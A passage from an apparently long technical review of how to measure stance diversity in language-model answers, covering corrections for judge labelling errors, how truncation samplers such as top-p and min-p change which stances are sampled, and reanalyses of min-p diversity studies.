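The test of the adjustment used samples of ten answers, with the entropy from 100 answers as an approximation of the true value. The adjusted estimate had the lowest error of the three estimators compared for all 20 combinations of model and question set. On biomedical questions, the mean squared error ranged across models from 1.64 to 2.04 for the simple estimate and from 0.69 to 0.83 for the adjusted one.

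Ma and Yang (2025), in *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms*, estimate the overall pattern of common and rare groups rather than the share of each group separately. They look for the pattern that best explains how many groups appeared once, twice and so on. This pattern may include many groups too rare to have appeared in the sample, and the entropy estimate accounts for them. In their simulations, the simple estimate and the Miller–Madow correction did well when the sample was large relative to the number of groups, but much worse when there were 100,000 groups. The new method did well in most cases of both kinds.

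These estimators are of little use when the only labels are "for", "mixed" and "against", because the researcher already knows every possible label and needs to estimate how common each one is. If ten answers are all "for", there is no way to determine from the labels alone whether the model would answer "against" 0% or 5% of the time.

### What wrong labels add

If every answer supports compulsory voting but the judge labels 5% of them "against", the measured entropy is 0.29 bits instead of 0. A larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the same wrong value. The score alone can't distinguish this case from one where the model really opposes compulsory voting in 5% of its answers and the judge labels them all correctly.

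The false minority raises the number of stances from 1 to 2, but it raises the effective number only to 1.22 at $q = 1$ and 1.10 at $q = 2$. *The community ecology perspective of omics data*, which discusses large molecular datasets, similarly recommends orders above 1 because choices in data processing mostly affect rare items. However, real minorities also barely raise these scores.

Corrections for unseen groups can magnify the effect of label errors. Chiu and Chao (2016), in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, describe how DNA reading errors create false species that appear only once and distort estimates of how many species are missing. The same can happen with answers. If ten answers belong to one group, the true entropy is 0. If a classifier wrongly separates one of them, the simple entropy is 0.47 bits, and the coverage-adjusted estimator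 on which McCabe and colleagues built theirs gives 0.76 bits. Chiu and Chao replace the count of species seen once with an estimate based on those seen two, three and four times, but ten answers would rarely contain enough groups of those sizes to make that estimate work.

Errors can also reduce measured diversity. *Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that entailment models could not distinguish programs that do different things, so most of a model's programs ended up in a single group. A stance judge that labelled every mixed answer "for" would also make a model's answers look more uniform than they are.

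### Correcting the shares

With two labels and equal error rates, a researcher can work backwards from the observed share to the true one. Let $p$ be the true share of answers that are for, and let $e$ be the probability that the judge gets any answer wrong. The observed share $q$ contains the supporting answers that the judge labels correctly and the opposing answers that it labels incorrectly:

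$$q = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = e + p(1-2e)$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q-e}{1-2e}$$

If 90% of answers are "for" and the judge is wrong 5% of the time, it labels $0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 86\%$ of them "for". The correction gives $(0.86 - 0.05)/0.90 = 90\%$. These errors pull the shares toward an even split, so they inflate entropy most when nearly all answers take the same side.

| True share for | True entropy | Measured entropy with 5% errors |
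|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 bits | 0.29 bits |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.58 bits |
| 70% | 0.88 bits | 0.90 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Judges often recognise one side better than the other. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) both give the more general Rogan–Gladen formula. It uses the judge's sensitivity, the share of supporting answers that it labels "for", and its specificity, the share of opposing answers that it labels "against":

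$$p = \frac{q + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies this formula to 65,704 pairs of comments to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper make similar points. Its judge correctly labelled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. If such a judge called 10% of pairs similar, the corrected share would be 8.1%. The judge wrongly called 3.2% of the dissimilar pairs similar, so these errors alone could account for an observed share below 3.2%. The formula would then give a negative result, which the study sets to zero.

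The correction needs many answers. If a judge with a 5% error rate labels all ten answers to a question "for", the formula puts the share of supporters at 106%. The correction also can't identify which labels are wrong. To correct the entropy, a researcher has to correct the shares first and calculate the entropy from them.

### Correction with more than two labels

With three or more labels, a confusion matrix records how often the judge gives each label to answers of each true stance. The invented numbers below show a common pattern, in which the judge rarely confuses the two sides but has trouble with mixed answers.

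| True stance | Labelled "for" | Labelled "mixed" | Labelled "against" |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| Mixed | 15% | 75% | 10% |
| Against | 0% | 5% | 95% |

With true shares of 90%, 8% and 2%, this judge would report 88.5%, 8.8% and 2.7%. The reported share of "against" answers is about a third too high, mostly because the judge labels a tenth of the mixed answers "against". The entropy is 0.61 bits for the reported shares and 0.54 bits for the true ones. Let $M$ be the table with its rows and columns exchanged. The observed shares are then $\mathbf{q} = M\mathbf{p}$, so the true shares are $\mathbf{p} = M^{-1}\mathbf{q}$.

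*Whose Side Are You On?* (Oded, 2026) uses an inverse confusion matrix in a study of 2.7 million Reddit comments about the Israel–Gaza war. A classifier labels each comment pro-Israel, pro-Palestinian or undefined. On 1,057 comments that a person had labelled, it misclassified 12.9% of the pro-Israel comments as pro-Palestinian and 6.5% of the pro-Palestinian comments as pro-Israel.

Oded corrects the average properties of each side's comments instead of the shares. When a classifier puts some comments on the wrong side, the two groups' averages move closer together. Pro-Israel comments averaged a net score (upvotes minus downvotes) 5.26 points higher than the other side's, and the correction increased this gap to 6.78. Label errors therefore tend to hide differences between two groups but exaggerate diversity within a group that mostly agrees.

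The correction assumes that error rates stay the same over the 20 months of comments and don't depend on the property under study, but Oded points out that highly toxic or sarcastic comments may be harder to classify. Inverting the matrix also magnifies any inaccuracy in the estimated error rates. Oded therefore treats the corrected gap as an upper bound and the observed gap as a lower bound. The error rates come from comparison with a single annotator, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable disagreements.

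### When a sampler changes the error rate

The assumption that error rates are stable is especially doubtful when comparing samplers, because a more random sampler may produce text that is harder to label. For example, the entailment classifier that Kuhn and colleagues used became much less accurate at temperature 1.5.

Suppose a model supports compulsory voting in 90% of its answers under both a strict and a loose sampler. The judge mislabels 2% of the strict sampler's answers and 10% of the loose sampler's. The true entropy is 0.47 bits in both cases.

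| Method | Strict sampler | Loose sampler | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.52 bits | 0.68 bits | 0.16 bits |
| Correct both with the average error rate, 6% | 0.34 bits | 0.57 bits | 0.23 bits |
| Correct each with its own error rate | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 0 bits |

Without correction, the loose sampler appears to increase stance diversity even though the model's positions haven't changed. Correcting both samplers with the same error rate makes this false gain larger, because it subtracts too much from the strict sampler's minority share and too little from the loose sampler's.

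Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which correcting labels with shared error rates made a comparison between two models worse. Language models judged whether Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 had answered biology questions correctly. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the uncorrected labels put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the correction put it 33 points behind. The confidence intervals for both estimates excluded zero.

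The judges in that test were unusually poor. Fiedler measures their quality by Youden's $J$, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula. It is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one. Mistral Large scored 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. A stance judge with 5% errors on each side would score 0.90, so the correction would magnify mistakes in its error rates far less. But small differences can mislead even with better judges. On mathematics questions, the judges were much better and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction still showed a clear advantage for Qwen.

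### Human labels from every condition

To correct for this, a researcher needs human labels for a random sample of answers from each combination of sampler and temperature. The labellers should see the answers in mixed order, without knowing which sampler produced them. Comparing their labels with the judge's gives a separate confusion matrix for each combination.

The method that worked best in Fiedler's tests, PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the judge to refine them. In its basic form, the estimate is

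$$\hat p = \text{human share} + \lambda\,(\text{judge's share, all answers} - \text{judge's share, human-labelled answers})$$

Suppose a sampler produces 500 answers, and people label 50 of them and find that 10% are against. The judge labels 14% of the same 50 "against", and 16% of all 500. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is $10 + (16 - 14) = 12\%$. The method sets $\lambda$ close to zero when the judge is poor, so the estimate depends mainly on the human labels. In the biology test, the method correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8.

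The uncertainty in the final score should include the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* does this with a bootstrap that repeats the whole calculation 10,000 times. Each repetition resamples the papers and draws new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity. A study of samplers would resample questions instead of papers.

Measuring the error rate precisely can take many human labels. If people find five errors in 100 labels, the true error rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. If all the answers take the same stance, errors at those rates would create between 0.14 and 0.50 bits of false entropy. A hundred labels per sampler would probably be enough to distinguish error rates of 2% and 10%, but reliably distinguishing 5% from 7% would take about 2,200 per sampler.

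Rare stances are even harder to measure, because a random sample of 100 answers would contain only about two from a stance with a 2% share. One solution is for people to check a larger fraction of the answers that the judge places in the minority, then weight the results by how many answers the judge gave each label. They still need to check some of the majority, because it will contain any minority answers the judge missed.

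## How can a truncation rule change the stance that is sampled?

A truncation rule can make two samplers differ in stance diversity by discarding the token that would have started an opposing answer. This difference is real, unlike the apparent one that arises when a judge makes more mistakes on one sampler's answers. The token probabilities in this section are constructed examples, except where the text names a source.

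### One opening word

Suppose a model starts its answer to "Should voting be compulsory?" with "Yes" 88% of the time, "No" 7% of the time and "It" 5% of the time. "It" always continues as "It depends" and leads to a mixed answer.

A split this uneven is realistic. In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) asked eight models multiple-choice questions, repeating each question 30 times in separate conversations. On subjective questions, such as how to vote in a presidential election, GPT-4o's most common choice accounted for up to 89% of its answers on average.

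With top-p at 0.9, the probability of "Yes" is just below the threshold, so the rule also keeps "No". Top-k with $k = 2$ keeps the same two tokens. Both rules remove the mixed answers and raise the share of "No" slightly, from 7% to 0.07/0.95 = 7.4%.

Top-p at 0.8 keeps only "Yes". Min-p at 0.1 also discards "No", because its threshold is 8.8%, a tenth of the top probability. Under either rule, every sampled answer supports compulsory voting.

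When a token is this close to the threshold, even the batch size could affect whether it is kept. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, found that next-token logits moved by up to 0.94 when they ran prompts in batches of 8 or 64 instead of one at a time. If the logit of "No" rose by that much relative to "Yes", its probability would go from 8% to 20% of the probability of "Yes", and min-p would keep it. Researchers should therefore use the same batch size for every sampler they compare.

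### Temperature before or after the cut

Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 is the same as taking the square root of each probability and rescaling. The three opening tokens then have probabilities of about 0.66, 0.19 and 0.16. The min-p threshold falls to 0.066, and all three pass it.

If the software truncates first, min-p discards "No" before the temperature is applied, so no temperature can restore it. The table shows the share of answers that start with "No".

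| Rule | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2, then truncation | Truncation, then temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 7.0% | 18.6% | 18.6% |
| Top-k, 2 | 7.4% | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| Top-p, 0.9 | 7.4% | 18.6% | 22.0% |
| Top-p, 0.8 | 0% | 22.0% | 0% |
| Min-p, 0.1 | 0% | 18.6% | 0% |

The order in which temperature and truncation are applied makes no difference to top-k, because temperature never changes which tokens rank highest. With min-p, the order determines whether the model ever opposes compulsory voting. A study that reports only "temperature 2, min-p 0.1" doesn't show which was applied first.

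When temperature is applied before the truncation rule, a small change in temperature can suddenly change how often a stance is sampled. With min-p at 0.1, the share of "No" rises from zero at a temperature of 1.09 to 9% at 1.1.

Nguyen and colleagues' rainbow example and Khanbayov and Kurban's experiments both applied temperature before truncation. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Min-k Sampling*, argue for truncating first. They object that under top-p and min-p, a higher temperature not only spreads probability among the plausible tokens but also lets in noise from the tail. Their rule sorts the raw logits and finds the steepest drop, dividing each drop by its rank so that early ones count more. It cuts there before applying the temperature. Temperature scales all the drops by the same factor, so the cut falls in the same place whatever the temperature.

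This protects against nonsense but can still remove a minority stance. If the three openings were the whole vocabulary, the steepest drop would come right after "Yes", and Min-k would keep only "Yes" at every temperature.

A threshold that adapts to temperature doesn't necessarily help either. *p-less Sampling* (Tan, Wu and Howard, 2025) sets the threshold to the sum of the squared probabilities, calculated after temperature is applied. In the example, that sum is 0.78 at temperature 1 and 0.49 at temperature 2, and the probability of "No" is below the threshold at both temperatures.

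### One stance in twelve wordings

Suppose every answer later reaches a step with twelve equally likely wordings, none of which affects the stance. Each has a probability of 8.3%. Min-p at 0.1 keeps all twelve, because its threshold is now only 0.83%. Top-p at 0.8 keeps ten, the fewest whose probabilities add up to at least 80%, and top-k still keeps two.

| Rule, at temperature 1 | Effective number of stances | Wordings kept |
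|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 1.57 | 12 |
| Top-p, 0.9 | 1.30 | 11 |
| Top-k, 2 | 1.30 | 2 |
| Top-p, 0.8 | 1 | 10 |
| Min-p, 0.1 | 1 | 12 |

Here, min-p keeps all the wordings but only one stance, while top-k keeps two stances but hardly any variety in wording. Min-p would therefore score as more diverse than top-k on word overlap, but less diverse on stance entropy.

Min-p removes more tokens where one token dominates and fewer where many tokens are equally likely. If a model puts most of its probability on one position but spreads it across many phrasings, min-p will cut variation in stance and keep variation in wording. The reverse happens when a model is split between positions but always phrases each one the same way.

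### How truncation can favour a minority

Truncation can increase the share of answers that take the less common stance. Suppose a model is asked whether voting should be compulsory, and its first token is "No" with probability 0.30 or one of seven affirmative openings, such as "Yes", "Absolutely" and "Definitely", with probability 0.10 each. Without truncation, 70% of answers support compulsory voting, but "No" is the most probable single token.

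Top-p at 0.6 keeps "No" and three of the affirmative openings, because these four have a total probability of exactly 0.60. Half of the answers now oppose compulsory voting. Truncation has made the answers more diverse in stance, raising the stance entropy from 0.88 bits to 1 bit.

A truncation rule compares individual tokens, so it can remove a stance whose probability is spread over many openings while keeping one whose probability is concentrated on a few. The effect resembles vote-splitting in an election, and stricter settings strengthen it.

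| Rule | Share of answers starting with "No" |
|---|---|
| No truncation, or min-p at 0.1 | 30% |
| Top-p, 0.6 | 50% |
| Min-p, 0.4 | 100% |
| Always take the most probable token | 100% |
| Locally typical sampling, 0.6 | 0% |

The last rule in the table, locally typical sampling, instead prefers tokens whose surprisal, $-\ln p$, is close to the average for the whole distribution. The average here is 1.97. The affirmative openings, at 2.30 each, are closer to it than "No", at 1.20, so the rule fills its quota with six affirmative openings and drops "No", the most probable token. Khanbayov and Kurban found that, with a quota of 0.2, the rule would have dropped the top token at 8.8% of the steps they logged from real models on maths and science problems.

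Top-p limits how much a single step can raise the probability of a stance. The kept tokens have a total probability of at least $p$, so rescaling multiplies each token's probability by at most $1/p$. This limit is 1.67 at $p = 0.6$, the factor by which "No" increased, and 1.11 at $p = 0.9$. The factors multiply if the stance depends on several steps.

### What truncation cannot do

At a fixed temperature, truncation cannot produce a stance that the untruncated sampler could not have produced. Let $Z_t$ be the total probability of the tokens that the rule keeps at step $t$. An answer made up entirely of kept tokens has the probability

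$$Q(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \frac{P(x_1,\dots,x_n)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n}$$

and any other answer has a probability of zero. $Q$ can therefore be above zero only where $P$ already was. In their work on truncated decoding trees, Li and colleagues describe this as pruning: the sampler follows the branches of a tree from which the rule has cut some and to which it has added none.

The softmax formula gives every token a probability above zero, so the untruncated sampler can in principle produce any stance, even if only once in a million answers. Finding a stance only in the truncated sample doesn't prove that truncation created it, because the untruncated sample may lack it by chance. If top-p at 0.6 raises a stance's probability from 2% to 3.3%, the chance that none of 50 answers takes that stance falls from 36% to 18%.

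The result also doesn't rank samplers by how many stances they allow. Khanbayov and Kurban show that most truncation rules keep the top-ranked tokens down to some cut-off, so at any step one rule's set contains the other's. They found no exception in nearly a billion logged cut-offs. But the stricter rule can change from one step to the next. In the voting example, min-p at 0.1 is stricter than top-k at the opening word and more lenient at the twelve wordings, so each sampler can produce answers that the other cannot.

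The formula also shows that truncation changes the relative probability of answers it doesn't rule out. Suppose two answers are equally likely without truncation, but the rule keeps 95% of the probability at each of 20 steps in the first answer and 99% at each of 20 steps in the second. Truncation then makes the first answer 2.3 times as likely as the second. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024) multiplied the fractions of probability kept at each step across whole texts and found that the product varied from text to text, though less for top-k with a large $k$.

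Rescaling the probabilities after truncation changes the share of answers taking each stance only at steps where the stance is still open. After that, it only moves probability between different ways of arguing for the same side.

### Stances that settle late

The first word doesn't always decide the stance, because many answers set out both sides and give a verdict at the end, if they give one at all. Several next words can lead to the same verdict, and a truncation rule removes that stance only if it discards all of them. Suppose an answer reaches "On balance, voting should", and the next word is "be" (compulsory) with a probability of 0.70, "remain" (optional) with 0.25, or "not" (be compulsory) with 0.05. Min-p at 0.1 discards "not" but keeps "remain", so the share of answers opposing compulsory voting falls only from 30% to 26%.

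Truncation can change the mix of stances more when an answer has many small chances to change direction. Suppose that at each of five points, one word has a 5% chance and turns the argument against compulsory voting, while another has a 95% chance and continues in favour. Without truncation, 23% of the answers end up opposed. Min-p at 0.1 and top-p at 0.9 both discard the 5% word every time, so no answers end up opposed.

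In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for change points in GPT-3.5's answers, where the distribution of final answers shifts suddenly and stays shifted. At each token of a single response, they tried every alternative with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten of them, and had the model complete the text 30 times from each.

The share of responses with a change point ranged from 0% on coin-flip puzzles to 63% on puzzles about the last letters of names. The position of the change points also depended on the task. In one physics question, the answer was undecided until the model wrote its first digit, where "9" had a probability of 54% and "8" had 29%. Top-p at 0.5 would have kept only the "9". In a maths problem, the most likely final answer depended on whether the next token was an opening parenthesis or "by", which a reader would be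 unlikely to guess from the text.

None of the seven tasks asked for an opinion. The closest was a story task in which the model had to use one of two supplied endings, and only 7% of those responses had a change point. That might mean the model usually leaned towards one ending from the start, but it is weak evidence of how often a model answering a question about compulsory voting could still take either side halfway through.

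Most differences between tokens don't affect the outcome. Khanbayov and Kurban ran pairs of samplers with shared random draws, so that both produced the same text until one drew a token that the other had discarded. With min-p at 0.05 and top-p at 0.95, 73% of the pairs had diverged within 256 tokens on school maths problems, but the accuracy of the two samplers barely differed. A researcher could use the same set-up to study stance, by finding the token where each pair of answers diverged and checking whether a judge gives them different stances.

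*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) outlines a method for tracing one answer, similar to that of Bigelow and colleagues. For the voting question, a researcher would cut an answer after each sentence, sample twenty continuations from each cut, and label their stances. The stance has settled at the cut where nearly all the continuations start to agree.

### Models that reason before answering

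Many recent models write out long reasoning before the answer that the user sees. Suppose that a model's reasoning ends in favour of compulsory voting in 88% of runs, against it in 7% and undecided in 5%. The visible answers then start with "Yes", "No" and "It" in the same proportions as in the first example. But after reasoning that ends against the proposal, "No" might have a probability of 99%, so min-p at 0.1 keeps it and the opposing answers remain. The sampler can still change their share, but only during the reasoning.

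Evidence suggests that a model's answer often settles well before its reasoning ends. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tracked the probability of the final answer after each reasoning step. The model typically went from shifting guesses to a stable answer within a single step, and later steps didn't change it. Stopping once the answer was stable shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little loss of performance.

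Some decisions may exist even earlier. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict whether the model would call an external tool. In some cases the probe predicted correctly before the model had produced any reasoning. When they pushed the activations toward the opposite decision, the model's behaviour flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) reviews other studies that also suggest decisions can precede reasoning.

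When repeated answers to the same prompt take different sides, the sampled tokens must have caused the difference. Before the first token is sampled, the activations are the same in every run, apart from numerical differences. If the stance were already final at that point, every answer would take the same side, the stance entropy would be zero, and truncation would have little to change.

Two other papers give reasons for caution about probe results. In the arithmetic-like tasks of *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), the answer the model would give usually became stably correct only near the end of the reasoning, regardless of what a probe could read earlier. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice questions. Just before the reasoning first mentioned an option that the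 model would later reject, the probe identified that option 79% of the time and the final answer only 30% of the time. It was apparently detecting what the model was about to mention. That experiment failed one of its control tests and used a weaker probe than earlier work, so it doesn't overturn the evidence for early decisions. None of these studies used opinion questions, and the point at which a reasoning model settles its stance on a contested question remains untested.

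### Settings that users cannot change

Some companies no longer let users control the sampler on their reasoning models. According to OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 does not support temperature, top-p or top-k, and OpenRouter ignores these settings if a user sends them. A researcher who didn't know this could compare two "samplers" that were identical. *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, includes a user's error message from a GPT-5 model that rejected a temperature of 0.1 and accepted only the default of 1. GPT-5.4 accepts temperature and top-p only with its reasoning switched off.

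A controlled comparison of truncation rules usually needs an open-weight model, which researchers can run on their own machines with access to the full token probabilities. They can then list the openings that each rule would keep, sample some continuations of each opening to see which stance it tends to lead to, and predict the effect on the stance shares before generating a full set of answers.

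## What happens when samplers are scored by wording and by stance?

To test whether scoring by stance changes how truncation rules compare, a researcher would sample many free-text answers to the same contested questions under several rules, then score each set for wording and for stance. The studies described here ran only parts of this test, although someone else may have run all of it. Tan and colleagues compared seven truncation rules, but only on wording, accuracy and story quality. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tried min-p on open-ended requests and measured the similarity of the answers' embeddings. Nguyen and colleagues, who introduced min-p, asked people to rate the diversity of stories. *More Is Not More* and *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* come closer to measuring stance because they compare opinions and perspectives, but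 they varied the temperature and the prompt, not the truncation rule.

### Wording scores at high temperatures

Tan and colleagues had language models answer QASC, a set of science questions, at temperatures from 0.5 to 2. They scored the answers for n-gram repetition, with higher scores meaning less repetition. At temperatures up to 1, every sampling rule scored between 0.62 and 0.64. At temperature 2, top-p reached 1.00 while min-p stayed at 0.64.

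They also had Llama 2 7B write stories for 100 prompts. An automated judge compared each story with one the model wrote at temperature 1 without truncation, so a win rate of 50% means equal quality. The table gives both scores at temperatures 1, 1.5 and 2, in that order. Eta sampling works like epsilon sampling but lowers the probability floor when the distribution is flat. Mirostat keeps adjusting its cut-off to hold the surprisal of sampled tokens near a target.

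| Rule | Wording score, science answers | Win rate, stories |
|---|---|---|
| Top-p | 0.62, 0.73, 1.00 | 62%, 4%, 0% |
| Epsilon | 0.63, 0.75, 0.98 | 62%, 2%, 0% |
| Eta | 0.63, 0.79, 1.00 | 59%, 1%, 0% |
| Mirostat | 0.63, 0.79, 0.76 | 57%, 5%, 27% |
| Min-p | 0.62, 0.62, 0.64 | 57%, 58%, 49% |
| p-less | 0.63, 0.63, 0.64 | 55%, 58%, 66% |

Top-p's wording score rose with temperature while the quality of its stories fell sharply. The two scores come from different tasks, but top-p was also less accurate than min-p on QASC itself. Averaged over the temperature range, Llama 2 7B answered about 39% of the questions correctly with top-p and 50% with min-p. Llama 3 70B answered 78% correctly with top-p and 90% with min-p.

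A higher temperature doesn't always make wording more varied. With Mirostat, the wording score peaked at temperature 1.5 and then fell slightly. The stories were also worst at 1.5 and partly recovered at 2.

On a contested question, a wording score like this could mislead at both ends of the temperature range. At temperature 2, it would rank top-p far above min-p, although a stance judge might find no position in many of top-p's answers. At temperature 1, it would give the rules equal scores even if one of them had removed every opposing answer.

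This metric may also not measure differences between answers at all, because it appears to count repetition within each text. If so, a model that gave the same answer ten times could score as high as one that gave ten different answers.

### Min-p on open-ended requests

Jiang and colleagues took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and sampled 50 answers to each request from each of 25 models. They first used top-p at 0.9 and temperature 1, then min-p at 0.1 and temperature 2.

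| Setting | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-p 0.9, temperature 1 | About 92% | 79% |
| Min-p 0.1, temperature 2 | 81% | 61.2% |

Each top-p figure is the share of requests whose answers had an average similarity above the threshold. The min-p figures are probably shares of requests too. Jiang and colleagues describe them as shares of answer pairs, but they used the same set-up for both tests, and the caption of their min-p chart refers to average similarity.

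In that case, the answers became less similar under the second setting. The share of requests above 0.8 fell by about 18 percentage points. Jiang and colleagues emphasise how much similarity remained, and argue that changes to training need to accompany changes to decoding.

The comparison can't show how much of the drop in similarity was due to min-p, because the temperature changed as well. Separating the two effects would also require testing top-p at temperature 2 and min-p at temperature 1. Top-p at temperature 2 might well have produced the lowest similarity of all, since incoherent answers rarely resemble each other.

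The 81% is also less striking than it sounds, because Schaeffer and colleagues found that 54% to 61% of pairs of answers with different ideas exceed 0.7 when both answer the same prompt. If the 81% refers to requests, the share of prompts is a more suitable baseline than the share of pairs. Answers with different ideas typically exceeded 0.7 for 30 of 50 prompts (60%) with geometric clusters and 8 of 15 prompts (53%) with labelled ideas. These shares are close to those for pairs, so the choice of baseline makes little difference at this threshold.

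The requests limit how well the test can measure differences in stance. Jiang and colleagues drew them from a larger collection in which 58% of requests asked for creative content. One of their examples asks for a description of a range of iPhone cases, and two such descriptions can differ completely without disagreeing.

### Does min-p increase diversity at all?

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that min-p may not increase diversity, which would be another reason the answers stayed similar. They rely on *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025), an earlier reanalysis of the min-p experiments. The two papers share two authors, so they aren't independent evidence.

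The dispute is mainly about a study in which Nguyen and colleagues had people score texts for quality and diversity. The texts came from min-p, top-p and untruncated sampling at temperatures 1, 2 and 3, and min-p and top-p each had a strict and a loose setting. Nguyen and colleagues wrote that min-p "consistently scored higher than top-p sampling across all settings", and supported this with a single statistical test on the pooled scores.

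The reanalysis objects to the test on pooled scores, which can show that min-p did better on average, but not that it did better in every setting. It also objects to the strict top-p setting of 0.1, which leaves only the most probable token whenever that token has a probability of at least 10%. A low diversity score at that setting is weak evidence about top-p as people normally use it. The third objection is that the first version of the min-p paper left out the scores for untruncated sampling, which made up a third of the data.

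Schaeffer and colleagues therefore tested each comparison in the loose setting separately, using scores from 53 people. Each number below is the probability of a diversity advantage at least as large as the one observed if min-p were no better.

| Comparison | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-p against untruncated sampling | 0.378 | 0.034 | 0.201 |
| Min-p against top-p | 0.006 | 0.078 | 0.195 |

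When there are many tests, some p-values will fall below the usual 0.05 significance threshold by chance. The reanalysis ran twelve tests, six on diversity and six on quality, so it used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests and here lowers it to about 0.004. Only one p-value was below the new threshold, for the difference in quality in the comparison with untruncated sampling at temperature 3.

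These results contradict the claim of a consistent advantage, but they don't show that min-p has no effect on diversity. Min-p had the higher average diversity score in all six comparisons, and the Bonferroni correction is strict. If it covered only the six diversity tests, the threshold would be 0.008, and min-p's advantage over top-p at temperature 1 would be significant.

According to the reanalysis, Nguyen and colleagues responded by adding the missing scores to their results table and calling the strict settings "quite experimental". They also ran a second study with new participants, who read complete stories instead of three short paragraphs. They replaced the top-p settings of 0.1 and 0.9 with 0.9 and 0.95, changed the scoring instructions, and gave participants more time to read.

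The second study also applied the temperature before truncation instead of after it, so the two studies tested different samplers under the same name.

In the second study, min-p led in the loose setting at temperature 2 and in the strict setting at temperature 3. Nguyen and colleagues took this to confirm their claim. Schaeffer and colleagues object that min-p's own scores for quality and diversity were lower in those two conditions than in the loose setting at temperature 1 and the strict setting at temperature 2. A user who is free to choose the temperature would therefore gain nothing from min-p, though one who needs a high temperature for some other reason might still prefer it.

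The second study also gives a reason to be cautious about wording scores. In the loose setting, people rated min-p's stories as less diverse at temperature 2 than at temperature 1, even though a higher temperature usually makes wording more varied. The raters may have been reacting to a loss of coherence, or they may have seen only superficial differences.

Both sides' accuracy results could be right, even though they seem to contradict each other, because min-p can lose less accuracy at high temperatures without being more accurate at its best setting. Schaeffer and colleagues tested four samplers on school maths problems at 31 temperatures, with six settings each for top-k, top-p and min-p. When they allowed each sampler the same number of attempts to find its best setting, min-p was mostly no better than the others. In Tan and colleagues' tests, min-p was clearly more accurate than top-p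 when averaged over temperatures up to 2.

Neither human study recorded what position each text took. Even if min-p's advantage in rated diversity were certain, it could come from more varied plots and styles rather than more varied positions.

### Temperature compared with a one-sentence role

*More Is Not More* put 100 open-ended questions to seven models and collected 20 answers per question from each. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 had a negligible effect on its main score, the average embedding distance between extracted opinions. The study also compared the opinions directly and found that those at the two temperatures differed no more than those in two random halves of the answers at a single temperature. About 30% of the groups of opinions in one half had no close match in the other.

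Persona prompting, which tells the model to answer as a particular kind of person, had a much larger effect. The study used 20 one-sentence roles, such as "You are an elementary school teacher", and collected one answer from each. This raised the distance score on all seven models, by about 2.5 times as much as the best simple alternative, which assigned the model one of five personality descriptions. Instructing the model to consider diverse perspectives barely changed the score.

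On three of the seven models, adding a name, age, race, gender and location to the persona's occupation lowered the score. The study suggests that occupations call up a broad range of associations, while the extra details may push the model towards stereotypes.

A role and a sampler act on different parts of the variation, though. The 20 answers with roles come from 20 different prompts. The entropy of stances across all of them has two parts:

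$$H(\text{stance}) = H(\text{stance} \mid \text{prompt}) + I(\text{stance};\text{prompt})$$

The first term is the average stance entropy of repeated answers to the same prompt. The second is the information the prompt gives about the stance. Suppose the model always supports compulsory voting in ten of the roles and always opposes it in the other ten. The 20 answers then have a stance entropy of 1 bit, but repeated answers to any single prompt would have a stance entropy of 0. Truncation and temperature act on the answers to each prompt, so they can raise or lower the stance entropy within a role. The study has only one answer per role, which isn't enough to estimate how large each term is.

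The negligible effect of temperature is also compatible with a small change in stance. If a model opens 5% of its answers with "No" and the rest with "Yes" at temperature 1, it would open 1.5% with "No" at temperature 0.7. A set of 20 answers would then contain, on average, one "No" at temperature 1 and 0.3 at temperature 0.7.

This would hardly change the distance score. If only one of the roughly 17 opinions in each answer is the verdict, about 0.3% of opinion pairs consist of two verdicts. An extra opposing verdict would raise the score noticeably only if the model also gave different supporting opinions. The result is therefore good evidence that a temperature of 1.0 doesn't add many new considerations, but weaker evidence that it doesn't change how often the model switches sides.

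### Star ratings in book reviews

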